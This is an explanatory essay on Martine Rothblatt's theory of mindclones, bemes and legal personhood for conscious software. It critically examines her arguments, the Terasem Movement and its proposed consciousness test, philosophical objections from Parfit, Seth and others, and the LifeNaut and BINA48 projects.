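# Martine Rothblatt on mindclones, digital consciousness and legal personhood for AI

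## Who is Martine Rothblatt, and what does she mean by a mindclone?

Martine Rothblatt (born 1954) is an American lawyer, entrepreneur and writer who founded Sirius Satellite Radio and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. Since the early 2000s she has also argued that software built from the records of a person's life could be conscious, could continue that person's identity, and should then have rights in law. Her central claim fits on one line:

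mindfile + mindware = mindclone

A mindfile is a stored collection of data about a person, such as videos, writings, photographs and questionnaire answers, meant to capture their memory and personality. According to the publisher of Rothblatt's *Virtually Human* (2014), her main book on the subject, anyone who posts on Facebook, shares photographs on Instagram or keeps a blog has already started one. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, Rothblatt also counted records that people leave without meaning to, such as Amazon purchases and the log of an ID card swiped at an office door.

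Mindware is hypothetical software that would turn a mindfile into a conscious mind. Rothblatt compares it to the operating system of a phone or computer. Phones already run narrow programs that find a route through an unfamiliar city or pick one face out of fifty photographs. She expects engineers to join hundreds or thousands of such programs and feed them one person's data.

The result would be a mindclone, the conscious software counterpart of that particular person. Rothblatt suggests that someone unsure whether to go out with a new acquaintance could talk it over with their mindclone instead of debating it in their own head. A hospital might consult an unconscious patient's mindclone about resuscitation. In her later writing, Rothblatt calls a conscious software person who is nobody's counterpart a "beman".

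Mindware does not yet exist, although mindfiles do. Chatbots can now imitate a person's style from such records, but mindware would have to produce a mindclone, which is conscious by definition.

### From satellites to minds

Rothblatt earned law and business degrees at UCLA in 1981 and went into satellite law in Washington, where she sought regulators' approval for systems that had often not yet been built. She founded Sirius in 1990. She later wrote that people had learned from telephones and broadcasting to have their bodies in one place and their minds in another, and she presented living as several copies of oneself as the next step.

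Rothblatt founded United Therapeutics in 1996 to find a treatment for her daughter's pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare lung disease. The company sells drugs for the disease and is trying to manufacture transplantable organs, which she described to Knowledge at Wharton as another type of medicine. In her writing on minds, she extends this idea from replacement hips and heart valves to replacement brain circuitry.

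Martine Rothblatt is the founder, Chairperson and Chief Executive Officer of United Therapeutics, according to the company's biography, *Martine Rothblatt*. She shared the chief executive's post for a while in the mid-2010s. BioWorld's *Appointments and advancements* (2016) records that she became sole chief executive again.

Rothblatt earned a doctorate in medical ethics from the University of London in 2001, with a thesis on transplants from animals to humans. Such transplants could spread new viruses to people who never agreed to the operation. In response to that problem, she developed a method for governing risky technology, which she calls geoethics. It requires consent from those at risk, benefits for them and independent oversight.

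Her confidence about computers came from reading the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. She told Bok in *Off the Cuff*, an interview for Oberlin College's student newspaper, that Kurzweil had plotted the processing power of computers against that of animal and human minds, and that the lines crossed at around 2030. She found this "completely persuasive".

### Genes, memes and bemes

Rothblatt sets out the theory behind the mindclone in *Are we Transbemans yet?* (2008), an essay in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. She builds it on an analogy with heredity. Cells copy genes and use them to make proteins. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that culture has a similar unit, the meme, which people copy from one another. Rothblatt's example is the idea "war is bad", which can mutate as it passes between people into "war is always bad" or even "war is good".

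Rothblatt also uses the term "beme", which she adapted from "morpheme", the linguists' word for the smallest unit of meaning. A beme is the smallest unit of a person's character. Examples include the image of one's mother, a leaning towards honesty and a way of smiling. Most bemes are not memes, since few of them spread through a culture. But she says they act like genes, in that a beme produces behaviour as a gene produces a protein, and bemes can replicate, combine and mutate.

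Rothblatt writes that the "beme", her term for a unit of character, "is mightier than the gene". She cites marriage as evidence, since most people are closest to a spouse or friend with whom they share no special ancestry, and the tie lasts only if each values the other's character. This is good evidence that people can care more about character than about kinship, but it doesn't show whether character comes in units.

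Biologists traditionally define a species as a set of organisms that can interbreed. If people can also interbreed through bemes, Rothblatt reasons, they have outgrown the definition of *Homo sapiens*. She describes the process in three steps:

1. One person copies their mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values into a computer, or several people blend theirs. Much of this happens as a by-product of life online.
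2. Mindware organises the copied bemes into human patterns of thought. Rothblatt expects it to appear as computers approach 10^16 bits per second, her figure for the human mind, and as customers demand more lifelike avatars.
3. The law grants the apparently conscious result legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties.

The legal step is odd in an account of breeding, because a court's decision doesn't affect whether two animals can interbreed. Including it suggests that Rothblatt is using the vocabulary of biology to argue about who should belong to the community.

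She foresees several ways that software people could come into being. A living person might keep one or more mindclones and synchronise with them regularly. Another might leave instructions for someone to run mindware on their mindfile after brain death, and so feel that they had never died. Several people, biological or software, might also blend their bemes to create somebody new.

Only the blending resembles sexual reproduction, and even that resemblance is weak. Each gene has a place on a chromosome, so a mother's copy and a father's copy line up. Rothblatt gives no such rule for bemes, remarking only that they "need not follow the same sorting rules as DNA". If one parent is scrupulously honest and the other lies for convenience, we can't tell from her theory what the child will be like.

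Her point about speed is stronger. DNA takes a generation to copy, while digital files copy almost at once and could leave Earth before an asteroid hit. She concludes that a move from DNA to "BNA", her abbreviation for Beme Neural Architecture, would fulfil life's purpose. But she derives that purpose from the observation that living things propagate DNA, and a code that displaced DNA would defeat that purpose. Her conclusion follows only if she swaps "DNA" for "self-replicating code" partway through the argument. Even then, explaining which codes persisted through natural selection doesn't give anyone a reason to want more of them.

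### Can anyone count bemes?

Rothblatt proposed a Human Bemone Project to work out how many bemes a copy needs before it is as real as its original. She thought this had to be settled before psychologists could certify software as conscious. She modeled the project on the Human Genome Project, which set out to list human genes without listing all their variants. Researchers would list every irreducible element of mannerism, personality, memory and belief, but not every form each element could take. For example, "earliest memories of mother" would be an entry on the list, and any particular memory would be one of its possible states. She thought the project was feasible because anthropologists already had lists of human values, psychologists had tests for personality traits, and face-recognition programs could sort expressions.

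She also guessed that a copy would need far fewer bemes than its original had experiences, because people forget most of what happens to them. She put everything a typical person remembers at one terabyte, but according to her footnote, that is an estimate of the space needed to record 83 years of a person's life without video, not of how much the person remembers. For memory, she cited computer scientist Ralph Merkle's estimate of one gigabyte, a thousand times less.

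Her other argument is an analogy with the compact disc, which records a performance as a finite number of samples and still sounds equivalent. Engineers could choose the disc's sampling rate because they knew the highest pitch humans can hear. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for a personality, and Rothblatt concedes that probably only trial and error will show which bemes matter and in what proportion.

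Although biologists argue about where one gene ends and another begins, a gene has a physical carrier, a readable sequence and, in the standard case, a known route to a protein. Bemes have none of these. Rothblatt's three examples are a mental image, a disposition and a facial movement, which are different kinds of thing. She also gives no test for when to stop dividing, so honesty might be one beme, or honesty about money might be separate from honesty with friends. Psychologists do measure traits, and often get similar scores when they repeat the test, but a trait score shows where someone stands in a population, and you could not assemble the person from a set of such scores. For now the beme is an analogy, perhaps a helpful one for deciding what to record in a mindfile.

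### A new name for the species

Rothblatt wants to replace *Homo sapiens* with a wider category, *persona creatus*, that would include both people of flesh and people of software. She links the two with the "transbeman", a being made up partly or wholly of digitally stored bemes. On her account, anyone who keeps much of their life on a computer is already a transbeman.

Rothblatt (2006) had tried out the idea two years earlier in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*. She complained there that transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology, "sets up a class war between us and them", meaning the enhanced and those left behind. Transbemanism would instead put everyone in one species from the start.

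Rothblatt's purpose is political: she fears a clash between flesh-based and machine-based minds, and wants to counter in advance the argument that human rights are only for humans. She says that even if machines never become conscious, nothing will have been lost, and people who see themselves as products of their bemes may care less about ethnic descent.

It is hard to see what the new species adds to the moral case. Rothblatt holds that a life's substrate, the physical material on which a mind runs, is irrelevant to its value. If so, a conscious program would deserve consideration whatever its species. If species did matter, naming a new one would change whom the prejudice excludes but leave the prejudice in place. Her best reply is that names shape politics, and she does recommend the term partly as a "semantic framework" for fairness. That may be sound advice on persuasion, but the classification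 still depends on beme-breeding, and so on the beme.

### Freedom of form

Rothblatt also came to see substrate as irrelevant through her writing on gender. She came out publicly as transgender in 1994, and in *The Apartheid of Sex* (1995) she argued that labelling babies male or female would one day look as unfair as South Africa's racial identity cards. She holds that the biology of sex is a continuum, but the historian Harold Brackman points out, in an introduction to the second edition that appeared online in 2009, that her case does not depend on this. A reader who insists on a real difference between male and female bodies can still accept that it is too small to justify separate legal and social roles. In a passage republished as *Billions of Sexes (Part 2)* (2012), she compares sex to diabetes, a medical fact about a person that nobody would use as the basis for a legal category.

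The second edition came out in 2011 as *From Transgender to Transhuman: A Manifesto on the Freedom of Form*. Its preface describes choosing a gender as "merely an important subset of choosing one's form", a line quoted in Catholic World Report's *From transgender to transhuman*. In the book's closing chapter, Rothblatt argues that a person's conscious identity does not depend on the proportions of flesh, machinery and software, just as sexual identity does not depend on genitals, hormones and chromosomes. Rothblatt says a society that refused equal treatment to conscious software would be building an "apartheid of form", and elsewhere calls this prejudice "fleshism", in a remark quoted in Tittle's *PostGender*.

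Rothblatt pairs "feels this gender, therefore I am this gender" with a matching line about thinking consciously. But a first-person report carries authority only if someone is there to make it, and the analogy is weaker on this point. People who dispute a transgender woman's statement of her gender still take for granted that somebody is speaking, while with software that is what's in dispute.

She is more careful in another chapter, *Talking and Thinking About Sex* (2009). There she says the duty not to harm a software being applies once testers, who could be certified "cyber-psychologists" or "perhaps just plain people", have concluded that it has a human mind. On this reading, freedom of form means that if a mind exists, its material should not lower its legal status. Many people who doubt that software can be conscious could agree to that.

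Others would stop earlier. Some defenders of transgender people explain gender identity by the anatomy of the brain, and on that explanation tissue matters a good deal. Feminists have no single account of gender for Rothblatt to extend. *Posthuman Gender*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), contrasts radical feminists, who regard gender purely as a system of male dominance and want to abolish it, with queer theorists and others who find something liberating in mixed and ambiguous forms. If gender is a hierarchy imposed from outside, there is no inner identity to carry over to computers. Catholic World Report rejects the whole progression on religious grounds, under a subtitle about an "expanding culture of death".

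### The Terasem Movement

Rothblatt already had organisations working on the idea by the time she wrote about bemes. She founded the Terasem Movement with her wife, Bina Rothblatt. Some accounts date it to 2002 and others to 2004, because its parts started at different times. Terasem Movement, Inc., a charity in Melbourne Beach, Florida, was incorporated in 2002 to educate the public about greatly extending human life. It runs workshops and stores mindfiles. The Terasem Movement Foundation, based in Vermont, followed in 2004 and operates the mindfile website LifeNaut and the robot BINA48.

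The third body, Terasem Movement Transreligion, also dates from 2004. "Transreligion" means that people can join without leaving another faith. Its stated mission is to build a collective consciousness out of "joyful immortal extensions" of its members, whom it calls joiners. Its principles, the Truths of Terasem, rest on four beliefs: life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. The belief about God makes more sense alongside the 2006 article, in which Rothblatt describes God as "something we can build through our collective consciousness".

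Much of this comes from the novelist Octavia Butler, who invented a religion called Earthseed for *Parable of the Sower* (1993) and its sequel. Terasem is named after Earthseed, with "Tera" for Earth and "Sem" for seed. Butler's believers hold that God is change and that humanity's destiny is to take root among the stars. Rothblatt kept that destiny but gave it to software people, who in the 2006 article reproduce "at the speed of light", colonise the cosmos and so free themselves from dangers on Earth.

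Terasem also started two journals. The *Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* ran until 2014, and the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* was still appearing in 2025. Both have regularly published the movement's ideas, but their publisher exists to promote cyberconsciousness (Rothblatt's word for consciousness that runs on computers), so publication there is weak evidence that outside specialists accept those ideas.

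### Reaching a general audience

Rothblatt set out the theory in *Virtually Human*, which a trade publisher released in 2014 with a foreword by Kurzweil. The publisher's description uses the plainer terms mindfile, mindware and mindclone, and omits bemes and *persona creatus*. Rothblatt told Knowledge at Wharton that she wrote the book to prepare people. She said that conscious mindclones will arise, or at least that many humans will believe they have, and that some people will treat them horribly.

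The book also includes what she calls a "social acceptance of weirdness" chart, which tracks how practices that once repelled people became ordinary. Her favourite example is in vitro fertilisation, which many people once considered an abomination and which, by her figure, now accounts for about 2% of American births. The pattern is real, but the chart leaves out practices that people still find repellent. In vitro fertilisation also differs from creating a mindclone because the doctors who first tried it had no reason to doubt that the child would be conscious.

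*New York Magazine* published Lisa Miller's profile "The Trans-Everything CEO" the same year. Rothblatt was the highest-paid female chief executive in America in 2013, at $38 million, and the profile connected that fact with her gender transition, Terasem and the robot modelled on her wife. In 2015 she told her story at the TED conference, in a conversation with its curator, Chris Anderson, that covered satellite radio, her daughter's illness and BINA48.

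## Could a mindclone be conscious, and would it be the same person?

In an article on reviving people from their mindfiles, Rothblatt (2008) argued for conscious software by analogy with flight. Scientists assume that consciousness needs neurons, Rothblatt wrote, just as people assumed that flight needed feathers until the Wright brothers built an aeroplane. If thinking and feeling are things a brain does, as flying is something a bird does, engineers might produce them with computer hardware without copying the brain.

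The comparison shows that we can't conclude every possible mind must have neurons just because every mind anyone has met so far has had them, but it proves little more. An aeroplane does copy something from a bird, a wing that generates lift, and engineers could leave out the feathers because they knew what produced the lift. Nobody yet knows what produces consciousness in a brain, so nobody knows what a builder could safely leave out.

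A blogger at Authentic Bioethics objected in *what artificial intelligence proves* (2010) that a bird is a complete organism and a brain is not, so a bird's flight should be compared with a whole person's thought. Rothblatt can partly answer this because she expects mindclones to have virtual or robotic bodies, but she then needs to say how much of a body a mind requires.

In her 2009 essay *What is Mindware?*, Rothblatt proposes that thoughts and emotions are "patterns amongst symbols". The symbol for an apple is linked to its taste, to pictures of apples and to orchards a person has visited, and each link has a positive or negative feeling attached. Software could store the same links with the same weights, so that apples would come up in its conversation whenever they would have come up in the person's.

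Rothblatt gives little direct evidence that a mind contains nothing more. She names two rival views, the philosopher David Chalmers's (which she describes as a "metaphysical spirit") and the physicist Roger Penrose's theory of quantum events inside neurons. She says nobody can disprove either of them or, at present, her own view. She may be right, but that gives no reason to expect mindclones to be conscious.

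### How many personalities are there?

Rothblatt also argues that personality and memory are finite enough to capture. One of her illustrations uses the standard formula for the number of ways to choose m things from n when their order doesn't matter, n!/(m!(n−m)!). Suppose psychologists recognise 24 traits and each person has four dominant ones:

24!/(4! × 20!) = (24 × 23 × 22 × 21)/(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 10,626

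A short list of traits therefore yields many personality types, but too few to single out an individual. If eight billion people were spread evenly across the types, each would have about 750,000 members.

In the 2009 essay's finer version, mindware scores a person from −100 to +100 on each of five traits, which allows 201 scores per trait and 201^5, or about 328 billion, profiles. Rothblatt says the exact numbers don't matter, only that simple sorting can produce more profiles than there are people. She thinks this makes each person's profile unique. It probably doesn't, because most people score near the middle on most traits, so many would share profiles.

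Even unique trait scores would contain too little information to rebuild a person. Rothblatt's calculation gives 38 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store a five-letter word. A similar calculation in aleph.se (2012), with steps of 1% on the same five traits, gives about 33 bits. According to the same source, people really differ in their quirks, language, memories and ways of deciding, and somebody could have all five of your scores without sharing any of these.

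Rothblatt treats the profile as a first sketch. Mindware would add recollections and mannerisms to it, as a police artist adds details to a basic face. It would then run thousands of mock conversations, compare them with real ones in the mindfile, and stop once nobody could tell the two apart. Where the mindfile has gaps, mindware would make reasoned guesses or import general information about people from the same background. If a man never wrote about his father, mindware might give his mindclone a typical father for the man's time and place, and the mindclone would presumably remember that father as its own.

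The best case for her optimism is in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay on reconstructing people from what they leave behind. Human brains are far more alike than different, so a reconstruction could start from a generic human mind and use the records only for what is distinctive about one person, which would make the task much smaller. But somebody has to build the generic mind first, and Rothblatt herself places consciousness there. She says that with no mindfile at all, mindware would think and feel "as little as a newborn baby". The mindfile determines only whose mind it is, so counting how many different personalities there are can't tell us whether mindware would feel anything.

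### Judging from the outside

In her 2008 essay on bemes, her units of character, Rothblatt acknowledges that consciousness is subjective by nature, so only the self is aware of it. The law still has to decide who has it. She recalls Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it, and suggests that society agree on an outward test for consciousness and ask psychologists to apply it. Most owners already believe that their pets think and feel, and she expects people to believe the same of software that resembles them closely enough.

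Rothblatt compares people who will refuse to accept that mindclones are conscious with the racists who called enslaved Africans clever beasts of burden. Those racists lost the argument, she says, as people met Africans and read Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass.

Courts do have to decide cases before philosophers settle the question, but they would have weaker evidence of consciousness for a mindclone than for a person. When we judge that another person is conscious, we rely on their behaviour and also on their having the same kind of body and the same origins as ourselves. The racists had all of that evidence and disregarded it. With software, we have only the behaviour, and engineers would have adjusted the mindware until its behaviour matched a conscious person's records. We would see that match whether or not the software felt anything. In Nextgov's *Could We All Have Cyber Doppelgängers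 in the Future?* (2015), Rothblatt allows that a cyber human might be just "a fancy digital puppet".

### The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment

Rothblatt turned the idea of an outward test into a research design. She first sketched it in July 2007, in the lecture on which her 2008 article is based, and developed it in "The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment", a 2012 article in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. The null hypothesis is that software drawing on a mindfile cannot reproduce the consciousness of the person who left it. To reject it, researchers would go through these steps:

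1. A person builds up a mindfile and consents to its use.
2. Programmers, perhaps decades later, run mindware on it.
3. Psychologists interview the resulting software over the course of a year.
4. Psychologists compare what they heard with the person's recorded interactions in the mindfile, and judge whether the two show the same consciousness.

In the earlier version, Rothblatt (2008) had two psychologists each interview the living person for 25 hours over a year, and two more do the same with the software. If both teams put the probability of a match above 80%, the software would count as having the person's consciousness. The later version uses records instead of the living subject, which is practical if the person is long dead but gives the psychologists less to compare.

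The year of interviews comes from the "real life test" that transgender patients once had to complete before surgery, while psychologists confirmed that the patients' wish to change sex was settled. Rothblatt rightly notes that surgeons were willing to take an irreversible step based on psychologists' judgement of a private mental state. But those psychologists could assume that a patient had wants, and only had to judge what they were.

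The design is more demanding than the test proposed by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell a machine from a human. A machine could pass Turing's test by imitating any human convincingly, but Rothblatt's software would have to remain one particular person for a year, in interviews with professionals, without contradicting what that person said and did. Nobody has carried out the interviews because no mindware exists, and the proposed experiment is probably decades away.

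The 80% threshold is poorly supported. Rothblatt took it from the Self-Consciousness Scale, a questionnaire on matters such as how sensitive people are to their inner feelings. When undergraduates took it twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.79 on one part and 0.84 on another. These correlations measure how closely the second set of scores tracked the first across the whole group, but Rothblatt reads them as a probability of about 0.8 that the same person will produce the same score. Also, the scale measures how much people dwell on themselves, and the undergraduates with low scores were no less conscious than the rest.

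In the 2012 article, Rothblatt concedes two larger problems. The experiment compares software with records of a person, and even complete agreement among the psychologists could establish only a likeness, perhaps a very good one, and would not prove that the software is conscious.

She would also exclude psychologists who categorically deny that software can be conscious. We learn nothing about a case from a judge who is certain to say no, but the same is true of one who is certain to say yes, and excluding only the deniers biases the panel. Suppose 40 of every 100 psychologists reject cyberconsciousness outright, and 48 of the other 60 accept a particular mindclone as conscious. The panel would report 80% agreement, although fewer than half of the profession agrees. Its opinion on whether the mindclone resembles the original person might still be useful, but its opinion on consciousness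 would partly reflect how Rothblatt chose its members.

Dale Carrico, a rhetoric scholar and longtime critic of transhumanism, calls mind uploading pseudoscience. He argues that every mind we know of belongs to a living brain and body, and that people who call themselves materialists shouldn't treat that material as incidental. "Pseudoscience" seems too strong for Rothblatt's whole project, because she wrote down a null hypothesis and published the weaknesses of her own test. But the word does fit her hypothesis that stored records can regenerate a consciousness "when properly processed with mindware". The experiment could in principle succeed, but if a mindclone fails its interviews, a supporter can always say that the mindware wasn't good enough yet. No result would therefore count as failure, and Rothblatt sets no date by which she would give up.

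### Brains, bodies and fluent machines

Gerald Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies before turning to the brain, rejected the comparison between brains and computers. In an interview with Kruglinski (2009), *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*, he explained that neurons form many connections in infancy, which experience then prunes. The result depends on the individual's history, and he thought it could not be repeated even in conjoined twins. A brain must also make sense of an unpredictable world that doesn't provide clear input for an algorithm.

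Edelman's views conflict with Rothblatt's in part, but she could accept nearly all of what he said about making a conscious artefact. He told Kruglinski that scientists would someday make one, and that it would not be alive. His laboratory was working towards this goal. It had simulated a million neurons with almost half a billion connections, and the simulation produced activity of its own without any input. He also proposed an outward test, in which the artefact would report its experiences in some kind of language while scientists kept changing the questions and never told it what they were testing.

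Edelman said in *Conscious artifacts* that an artefact without a human body would have a different kind of consciousness from ours, and he told the interviewer in NPQ's *Neural Darwinism* (2004) that "When the body goes, we go." If he was right, somebody may one day build a conscious machine, but a mindclone of the kind Rothblatt proposes won't be the person who died.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, also doubts that the machine would be conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026), he argues that people think AI might be conscious largely because it uses language. He knows of nobody who thinks that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although it is built much like the chatbots that persuade people. A mindclone would be even more persuasive because it would talk like someone we knew.

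Seth mainly argues against computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Designers separate a computer's software from its hardware so that one program can run on many machines. Brains did not have to evolve this separation, and Seth sees no clear division in them between "mindware" and "wetware" ("mindware" is also Rothblatt's word, but he uses it in a different sense). He also argues that simulating something doesn't generally produce it. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and a model of a brain would be conscious only if consciousness were itself a computation. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, but admits that he has no conclusive argument for this and that his is a minority view.

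Functionalists have a good reply, a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The patient's behaviour never changes. It is hard to believe that their experience fades away while they sincerely report that everything feels normal, so the organisation of the parts seems to matter and the material doesn't. Functionalists can accept that a simulated storm is dry, because they think minds are more like calculators, which really do add even when simulated.

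This thought experiment is most closely associated with Chalmers, whom Rothblatt listed among her opponents. Seth answers that the replacement could never begin. Some neurons appear to fire to clear out waste products, so a perfect substitute would need a metabolism too. That makes the operation look hopeless in practice. A functionalist can reply that waste disposal isn't part of the mind, so the substitute may skip it, but we don't know which of a neuron's activities count, as this reply assumes we do.

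If the functionalists are right, some programs could be conscious, but Rothblatt still has to show that a program fitted to somebody's records is one of them. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, discusses replacing a brain gradually, or scanning it and loading the result into a computer. Both methods try to preserve the brain's organisation. A mindfile preserves only what the brain produced, and systems organised very differently could produce the same emails.

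### One person in two places

Rothblatt thinks a conscious mindclone of you would be you, though it might instead be a new person. On her blog *Mindclones* (2009), she wrote that if your body died and you had a mindclone, you would not feel that you had died, though you would miss your body more than amputees miss their limbs.

Rothblatt doesn't claim that a mindclone would be an exact copy, but she argues in the post *How Can a Mindclone Be an Exact Copy of a Person's Mind?* (2011) that nobody is an exact copy of their earlier self either. She cites the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that within an hour people forget more than half of what they take in, and that after a few days they keep about a fifth. Yet we still regard a woman of 30 as the person she was at 20. Rothblatt concludes that a mindclone would need only the core memories and a similar pattern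 of forgetting, which mindware could estimate. If someone's recorded conversations cover last week's sports scores in detail but last month's only vaguely, mindware would fit a forgetting curve to the difference and apply it to other subjects the person cared about equally. She reasons that since the self survives all this change, it can survive a change of substrate.

Ordinary change differs from copying because each stage of a life grows out of the one before and replaces it, whereas a mindclone can start running while its original is still alive. Rothblatt's other comparison, between a mechanical brain and a mechanical heart, has a similar weakness. A mechanical heart supports a patient who exists throughout the operation, but after brain death there is no patient left for mindware to support.

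In the same post, Rothblatt says that feeling a "oneness of personal identity" is what counts. A mindclone would very likely report that feeling, because it would have the original's memories. Any other mindclone made from the same mindfile would very likely report it too.

Rothblatt holds that a mindclone and its original are one person, even when the original is in the next room. In the essay on bemes, she imagines a single mind living in several bodies, which could make love and play soccer at the same time and combine their memories every day or so. In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Rothblatt (2012) considers the objection that such copies would soon have different experiences and become different people. She replies that each of us is already full of conflicting thoughts and feelings, and that when we say we are "of two minds", nobody concludes that we are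 two people.

### When copies diverge

Suppose Ana dies and her family starts two mindclones from her mindfile, one in Lisbon and one in Toronto, which never synchronise. A year later the first has married, and the second has become religious and stopped speaking to the family. Both remember Ana's childhood, and neither has the better claim to be her. If both are Ana, they must be the same person as each other. Yet neither knows what the other did yesterday, and one could be in agony while the other slept.

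Being "of two minds" is a poor model for a person and their mindclone. Someone torn between two jobs can weigh both at once, which is why the choice is painful. But a person and their mindclone, one in Lisbon and the other in Toronto, would have to send each other messages to weigh anything together, as any two people would.

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be just one of them, since nothing favours either, and he can't be both, since they are two separate people. So, strictly, he is neither. But Parfit denied that this was as bad as death. If only one patient had woken up, we would say he had survived, and his relation to each patient contains everything it would have contained in that case.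 He concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity is an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits, and a person can have it with two successors at once.

Parfit gives Rothblatt a reason why a dying person might care about their mindclone much as they would about their own future. This reason applies only if the mindclone is conscious and psychologically continuous with the person, and a mind partly filled in by guesswork is less continuous. Parfit's view also conflicts with her claim that the original and any mindclones are a single person. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who thinks uploading is possible, likewise calls the result "a new and equally valid version of that person", in a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019).

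Another of Parfit's cases tests Rothblatt's promise that you would not feel you had died. A machine on Earth scans him and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves the original alive with a damaged heart and a few days to live. The replica will feel that he has carried on, while the man on Earth will feel himself dying. Parfit thought that having a replica was about as good as ordinary survival, though he knew this was hard to believe. Rothblatt's promise is true of the mindclone, but a dying patient wants to know whether it is also true of them.

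In her 2012 paper, Rothblatt concedes that some versions will want an identity of their own, and she compares their separation to a divorce. This is difficult to square with the rest of the paper, because a divorcing couple are already two people before they go to court. If psychologists can certify that a version has become "sufficiently differentiated" to count as a new person, then its differences made it one, and the same differences would make a version a new person even if it never applied.

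Rothblatt's view is more plausible for copies that synchronise constantly. If each copy received the other's memories every evening and one machine failed, the survivor would lose only a few hours, much as people do after a concussion. "One person in two places" would then be a reasonable description. It becomes less reasonable the longer the copies go without synchronising, and it does not fit the Lisbon and Toronto copies, who are two people with the same childhood.

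## What have LifeNaut, BINA48 and Marvatar shown?

Rothblatt's organisations have spent about twenty years collecting mindfiles, and they own a robot head that talks using one. In 2025, a digital persona of Rothblatt moderated a public event. All three give some evidence of how much of a person a mindfile can capture, though none is a mindclone.

### Filling a mindfile

Terasem ran two websites, LifeNaut and CyBeRev, where anyone could start a mindfile for free. LifeNaut users upload photographs, videos, writings and voice samples. They can also turn a photograph of themselves into a talking avatar and train it by chatting with it. Most chatbots of the 2000s matched words in a question to stored replies, with poor results. Bruce Duncan, the managing director of the Terasem Movement Foundation, admitted to Ives of Seven Days, a Vermont weekly, that the site's own avatar was still obviously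 not human.

CyBeRev relied more on questionnaires. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge wrote inventories of over 100,000 statements for it, and users rated each statement twice, for how far they agreed with it and how important it was to them. Two people might both agree that punctuality is a virtue, but the importance rating would show whether it mattered more to one of them. At five seconds a rating, the full set would take about 280 hours. CyBeRev also asked users whether they consented to be revived as a cyberconscious being.

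Few people seem to have gone that far. By 2009, about 200 of LifeNaut's 7,000 registered users, under 3%, had made an avatar from their mindfile. In August 2011 each site had about 500 participants, so most of the registered users had presumably stopped or never started. A 2014 *Time* article quoted by MercatorNet put the number of free accounts at more than 32,000, and Picard later reported in Seven Days that more than 45,000 people had contributed material. These totals indicate interest but don't show how many people left enough material to work with. Novoa (2025), in *Mindfile and Mindware*, estimates that a strong mindfile takes twenty minutes a day for about five years, or some 600 hours.

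In 2024 Duncan and the developer Matt Stevenson finished merging the two sites. The merged site kept the LifeNaut name and includes expanded versions of Bainbridge's questionnaires. Terasem now lists Terasem Movement, Inc., the Florida charity that had stored mindfiles, as dissolved. This matters because the mindfiles may have to be preserved for decades before mindware exists. When Picard visited the Foundation, Duncan was its only employee, and the Rothblatts funded it.

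The Foundation also offers to store DNA. Picard reported that, for a one-time fee of $99, users could mail in cheek cells, which the Foundation would keep in liquid nitrogen "in perpetuity". The hope is that someone will eventually grow a body from the cells and load the mindfile into it. But DNA holds none of a person's memories, so the new body would be something like a much younger identical twin, and everything personal would still have to come from the mindfile.

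Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, called LifeNaut a "fascinating experiment" but told Ives that it was "wildly optimistic" to expect a mindfile to recreate someone's consciousness from what they could write down. People have forgotten many of the things that shaped them, and nobody can judge how much influence those things had.

Terasem's supporters offer a partial answer, which is to ask other people. Novoa recommends adding contributions from friends, family and colleagues. In the same issue of the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, Bainbridge proposes linking the records of people who knew one another, including evidence of how they saw each other, and he tries this with the guests at a family wedding in 1939. This would recover some of what a person forgot or left out, but it wouldn't settle how much influence each of those things had, which was the other half of Brain's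 objection.

### Talking to BINA48

In 2007 Rothblatt commissioned the company Hanson Robotics to build a robot in the likeness of her wife, Bina Aspen Rothblatt. The company released it in 2010 as BINA48, a name it shares with a fictional computer in Rothblatt's mock trials. It has a head and shoulders but no limbs. Duncan interviewed Bina Rothblatt about her life, and the recordings went into the robot's mindfile. BINA48 produces an answer in four steps:

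1. A microphone picks up the question, and speech-recognition software turns it into text.
2. Chatbot software uses the mindfile to find or put together a reply.
3. Text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud.
4. Thirty-two motors under the rubber skin move the face, which can make 64 different expressions.

Two cameras and face-recognition software also let the robot identify frequent visitors. Its weakness is that each step depends on the one before. If the software mishears a word in the first step, the robot will answer the wrong question, with a facial expression to match that answer.

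The journalist Jon Ronson interviewed BINA48 in Vermont and described the meeting in *The Guardian* and in his book *Lost at Sea* (2012). The robot was so confused at first that its caretaker restarted it. Ronson wrote that the conversation "often descended into a crazed babble". Towards the end, though, BINA48 spoke clearly and accurately about Bina Rothblatt's brother.

The answers about the brother are the best part of the interview, but they show only that the software found the right part of the mindfile. A well-indexed set of recordings could have done the same. To find out whether BINA48 had captured anything more of Bina Rothblatt, Ronson would have needed to ask them both about something not in the mindfile and compare their answers.

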